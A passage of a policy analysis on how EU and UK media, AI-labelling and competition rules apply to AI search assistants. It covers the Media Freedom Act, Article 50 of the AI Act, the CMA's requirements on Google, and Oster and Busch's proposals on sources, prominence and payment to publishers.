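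A government could still cite Article 3 to defend a national rule. The Act lets member states adopt stricter rules in this field if those rules protect pluralism more and comply with other EU law. But it leaves the e-Commerce Directive and the DSA unaffected, so Google could still rely on both in objecting to the German orders.

Article 18 protects media content on very large online platforms. An outlet can declare to a platform, among other things, that it is editorially independent and follows recognised editorial standards. If the platform then wants to suspend or hide the outlet's content for breaching its terms, it must first give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply.

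Article 18 doesn't mention search engines. The Act defines the companies concerned as providers of an "online platform" that the Commission has designated as very large, and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. *Article 18 'Media privilege'*, a page by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says the article also covers large search engines, but the Act's definition is clear and should prevail. The Commission therefore left ChatGPT outside Article 18 by designating it as a search engine.

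Newspapers probably haven't lost much as a result. Article 18 applies when a platform acts against content that it considers incompatible with its terms. An assistant that reads one newspaper's report but links to another's hasn't applied any terms to the first. Even Grok, which operates inside a designated platform, could do this without triggering the article.

To get this protection, an outlet must also declare that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. An assistant's provider couldn't truthfully declare this about its answers. The provider usually wouldn't count as a media service provider anyway, because the Act reserves that term for those who offer programmes or press publications to the general public and have effective control over their selection.

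Article 22 requires member states to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism, separately from any competition review. If OpenAI bought a newspaper, the authority would have to consider OpenAI's other businesses, so ChatGPT's influence on opinion would count. But OpenAI could gain similar influence by licensing the newspaper's articles and citing that newspaper most often, or by attracting more users, and Article 22 covers neither. Carragher's extreme scenario of rising concentration in US news involves no merger.

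From May 2027, Article 20 of the Act will give users the right to change the default settings of devices and interfaces that control access to media programmes, and will oblige manufacturers to keep each outlet's branding visible. It might cover a television's voice assistant that picks the evening news. It won't cover an assistant that rewrites newspaper articles, because the Act defines a programme as moving images or sounds.

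### The AI Act's label for texts on public matters

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to generate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is artificial. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

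If the local newspaper uses AI to write its report on the acquittal, the report needs no label as long as an editor checks it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. It does need a label if the newspaper's software publishes it unread. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so even a hurried check qualifies. An assistant's provider can't use this exception for live answers, because nobody checks them before users see them.

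It is less clear whether the duty applies to assistants at all, and Oster and Busch leave the question open. One difficulty is that the text must inform "the public", which fits an overview shown to thousands of people better than a reply to one resident. Another is that the same assistant answers questions about elections and about celebrity gossip, and only the former clearly concern the public interest. Oster and Busch think lawmakers had automated journalism in mind. The German Länder (2025) similarly read the rule as addressing the press, websites, blogs and social media posts that report news and contribute to public opinion. On that reading, a small news blog might have to label a text that ChatGPT could produce without a label.

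The practical difference is small, because Article 50(2) separately requires the makers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS newsletter* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, this summer's amendment of the AI Act, gave makers until 2 December to comply for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. That period has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The amendment didn't postpone Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August.

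Neither rule does much about the false conviction. Someone who uses a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and the label doesn't identify the newspaper behind a claim or show whether the claim is true. Marking could be more useful once the text leaves the assistant. If the resident pasted the answer into a local forum and the mark survived, the forum's software might detect that it was generated.

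### Ofcom and "answer engines"

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, calls search services that generate answers "answer engines". Its formal role in protecting media plurality mainly concerns mergers and the ownership of news outlets. In a 2022 discussion document, it warned that the plurality rules weren't designed for online intermediaries, which influence what news people see without owning a newspaper or a channel.

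Ofcom has clearer powers over online safety. In November 2024 it told companies that generative AI tools count as search services under the Online Safety Act if they search several websites. The resulting duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, so they would not normally cover a wrong closing time for polling stations or an answer that left out newspaper C. The UK measure with the greatest effect on news publishers so far has come from the competition regulator.

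### What competition law can do for newspapers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in general search. This status applies to companies with substantial and entrenched market power, and it lets the CMA set rules for them without first finding that they broke the law. In June 2026 the CMA used this power to address a long-standing complaint. According to Negreiro, publishers' representatives claimed that publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews without also losing their place in ordinary results.

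The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from generated answers and from the training and fine-tuning of its models. Within search, publishers must be able to do this for a single page or a whole section of a site. Google may not demote a site or display it differently in ordinary results because its publisher has opted out. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, and to take reasonable steps to attribute that content clearly and accurately.

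The CMA says Google has nine months to comply and must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google considered page-level controls feasible but said they would take the full nine months. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will make the controls available worldwide, so newspapers in Germany could also benefit.

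Being able to opt out of Google's AI overviews doesn't necessarily give a newspaper much bargaining power. Suppose three local newspapers, A, B and C, cover the same story and only C opts out. C's ordinary link stays where it was, but Google can still write an overview from A and B, and C still loses the readers who stop there. If A and B opt out too, Google has no local reports to summarise and the overview may disappear. The three would gain most by leaving together, but if only one stayed, it would get all the overview's links. C has real bargaining power only over stories that nobody else has.

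Opting out can also make an answer less accurate. If only C reported the acquittal and C opts out, the overview may rely on A's old report of the charges and tell the resident that the councillor is still awaiting trial.

The CMA saw no convincing case for finer controls, which some publishers wanted so they could, for example, stay in AI Overviews but leave AI Mode. It also declined to require a special complaints procedure for attribution. If an overview falsely cited the local newspaper as its source for the conviction, the newspaper could tell the CMA, but Google only has to take reasonable steps, and one mistake wouldn't prove that it had failed to do so.

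A second requirement, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires objective and non-discriminatory criteria for ranking organic results, including those inside AI features. techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search* gives 17 December 2026 as the date it takes effect. A third requirement, on user choice, is still a proposal. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) shows that the regulator was analysing responses in late October.

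The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI. PPC Land reports that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI on them without payment, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on those videos. Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove that Google abused a dominant position. That usually takes years, but the case could lead to a large fine and changes across the EU.

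These measures help pluralism only indirectly. The CMA's rules bind Google but not OpenAI or Perplexity, and they define "publisher" as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a shopping site has the same rights as a newspaper. The rules could strengthen every publisher's bargaining position and still leave a region with one surviving newspaper. Oster and Busch similarly argue that the EU's Digital Markets Act cannot replace media law's aim of securing diversity.

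### A separate category for AI search

Oster and Busch want the German states to stop fitting assistants into the existing categories and create a new one for AI search. They see these services as standing between platforms and content providers, because the text is probably the provider's own but only algorithms control it. The new category would combine duties from both sides:

- The provider would be responsible for generated answers and would have to take all technically possible and necessary measures against invented statements and systematic distortion.
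- Every answer would have to name its sources and link to them, without charging extra for this.
- The provider would have to disclose how it trains its models and tell users when it tailors answers to their presumed interests. Oster and Busch's summary also calls for transparency about selection and ranking.
- It could not discriminate against journalism when generating an answer, and would have to make especially trustworthy outlets easy to find.

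The non-discrimination rule would close the State Media Treaty's gap for answers without links. The duty would apply as soon as the system chose what to use, and the provider would have to link to C as well.

Liability is the least settled part. Oster and Busch think it would be equally natural to give these services, in principle, the liability exemption that hosts have and impose special duties of care in return. But their list of duties makes the provider responsible for its answers. With an exemption, the councillor might have no claim over the first false answer if the provider had taken the required precautions.

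Mandatory links are also harder to provide than they may seem. An answer generated without a search has no retrieved source, so the provider would have to run a search every time or add a link afterwards. That added link may lead to a page on the same topic that the assistant did not use. To be useful, the rule would have to require a link to a page that supports the claim.

### Changes to the DSA and labels for sources

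Oster and Busch also want the DSA to state whether it covers AI search and whether the liability exemptions apply. The Commission's simplification package of November 2025 proposed no changes to the DSA, so they regard the review due by 17 November 2027 as the earliest realistic opportunity. The original DSA took 38 months from proposal to full application. At that pace, a proposal published with the review would fully apply from about January 2031.

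A narrow amendment could give people the right to report a false generated statement and receive a decision. The councillor currently has that right only if the assistant also counts as a host. Providers would then have to judge complaints about texts that often only one user had seen. Some people would report true statements, and a cautious provider might block those too.

The German public broadcasters ARD and ZDF made further demands in April 2026 in a joint paper with BDZV, MVFP and VAUNET, the associations for newspapers, magazines and private broadcasters. PPC Land reports that they want AI information services to follow rules on access, prominence, non-discrimination, financing and "sender identification", which means showing users which outlet the information comes from. All five organisations would benefit from such rules. ARD and ZDF are funded mainly by the licence fee and have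 most to gain from visibility, while the private companies need advertising and subscriptions.

**Source labels** could help the resident notice that the word "convicted" came from a report about the contractor, but they could also make errors more believable. If labels were no more reliable than the citations Xu and colleagues checked, overviews would average at least one claim credited to an outlet whose page didn't support it. A labelling rule should therefore require the provider to check the claim against the page before displaying the outlet's name.

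### Payment to publishers

Italy has the most developed payment model that the EU's Court of Justice has upheld. A 2019 EU directive gives press publishers the right to authorise online services' use of their publications. Italy requires platforms to negotiate with publishers, and if talks fail, the communications regulator AGCOM can calculate a fair, non-binding amount. Platforms must disclose the data needed to calculate it and may not reduce a publisher's visibility during negotiations. Fines can reach 1% of annual turnover. The court ruled on 12 May 2026 in a case brought by Meta, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

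The judgment also limits what such a system can do. Payment can be required only in return for permission to use a publication, so a platform that neither uses nor intends to use it owes nothing. The publishers' right also excludes individual words and very short extracts. An assistant that retells C's report in one new sentence might not need permission, even though C may still lose the reader.

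Oster and Busch suggest several ways around these problems, including collective licensing and an "AI levy" for creators. A levy wouldn't require proof of each use, but someone would have to decide how to divide the money. If €1 million were divided in proportion to the links in the earlier example, A would receive €700,000 and C €100,000, even if C had done most of the original reporting. Dividing it according to reporting costs would be fairer to C, but outsiders would have to judge which costs count as journalism.

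The proposals would affect the councillor and newspaper C quite differently:

| Proposal | The false conviction | Newspaper C, which alone reported the acquittal in detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory source links** | Remains, but is easier to check | Gets a link if the system used its report |
| **Ranking transparency** | No direct effect | Can see why it ranks behind A |
| **Non-discrimination in answers** | Little effect | Can object if the system regularly passes it over |
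| **Duty to prevent invented statements** | Less likely to appear | Little effect, unless the assistant answers fewer questions |
| **Prominence for trusted outlets** | Less likely if a trusted outlet reported the acquittal | Helps only if C qualifies |
| **Payment** | No effect | Brings in money, depending on the formula |

### Who decides which outlets to trust?

Prominence rules have long made certain channels easy to find on cable networks and television menus. Oster and Busch would apply the same idea to assistants, giving prominence to trusted outlets such as public broadcasters. However, a government could use such a rule to promote its own version of the news.

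Hungary shows that this risk is real. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, its public broadcaster interrupted its programmes in the summer of 2026, after a structural reform, to air an apology and pledge independence. An EU-wide rule favouring public broadcasters would have required assistants to promote this one before the reform as well as after it. A separate supervisor reduces the risk only if it is independent of the government, as the German states have argued about enforcing the AI Act.

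The Media Freedom Act offers a less direct method, in which an outlet declares that it meets published conditions, such as editorial independence and oversight by a regulator or a self-regulatory body. A platform can seek confirmation if it has reasonable doubts. The Act also mentions the Journalism Trust Initiative, a machine-readable standard that an assistant could process. Self-declaration gives governments less opportunity to favour individual outlets, but a captured outlet can still make a false declaration.

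Such conditions tend to favour established outlets. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The European Media Freedom Act unpacked* (2024) describes Article 18 as "preferential treatment" for curated media. A two-person local news site may lack the lawyers and press council membership that a large newspaper already has. Outlets will also dispute who qualifies. In Germany, a teleshopping channel has already tried and failed to get a place on the "public value" list for television.

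Reserving space for a trusted outlet can hurt a small one even when overall concentration falls. In the earlier example, A, B and C received 70%, 20% and 10% of links, which gave a concentration index of 5,400. Suppose a rule reserves a third of all links for the public broadcaster and the newspapers share the rest in the same proportions. The index falls to about 3,500, but the share of C, the outlet most at risk, also drops from 10% to 6.7%. A regulator should look at what happens to each outlet as well as at the index.

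A better rule would reward original reporting by requiring assistants to link to the outlet that first reported a story, whatever its size or reputation. This wouldn't require a list of trusted outlets, but the provider would need a reliable way to tell which outlet was first.

### Would assistants stop answering news questions?

A provider facing liability, payments and prominence duties could decide that including news isn't worthwhile. Google has some reason to think so, because removing European news publishers from search results had "no measurable impact" on its revenue in an experiment that Google published shortly before launching AI Overviews in Europe, heise online reports. Publishers saw this as a show of power. Because the experiment measured Google's revenue, it can't show what users lost.

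Companies do hold products back. Negreiro reports that by October 2025 AI Overviews were available in every EU country except France, and attributes the delay in Europe to regulation. The duty to take every technically possible measure against invented statements would give companies an especially strong incentive to hold back, because the most reliable measure is not to answer.

Refusing to answer prevents mistakes but also withholds correct information. If a system as accurate as the overviews in Oumi's February 2026 test refused every question, it would withhold about ten correct answers for each wrong one it prevented. The resident loses less if the refusal leads to a page of ordinary links, but gets nothing from a stand-alone chatbot that only declines to discuss politics.

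Lawmakers could reduce providers' incentive to refuse to answer by asking for "reasonable" measures, as the CMA does for attribution, and by requiring stricter checks only for serious accusations and voting information. They could also require providers that decline to answer to show links to news reports instead.

### The providers' freedom of expression

Providers can also object that the state may not dictate what their assistants write. Oster and Busch don't think an AI system has fundamental rights of its own, but they think the company behind it has the freedom to run a business and, in principle, freedom of expression, which includes choosing its means of communication. They reject the view that generated text falls entirely outside this protection because it may be false.

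Any new duty must therefore be proportionate. A court would weigh the provider's freedom against protecting reputations, keeping public debate undistorted and giving others a fair chance to be heard. As in the Munich case, the provider's freedom would probably carry less weight because no human chose the words.

Duties to disclose sources and explain selection would probably pass this test, since the provider could still write what it liked. Reserving a link for a particular outlet would interfere more, but it resembles existing rules for television menus. The state would interfere most if it told the provider whose account to adopt in the answer. Prominence in the answer would also influence opinion most, since few users open the links.
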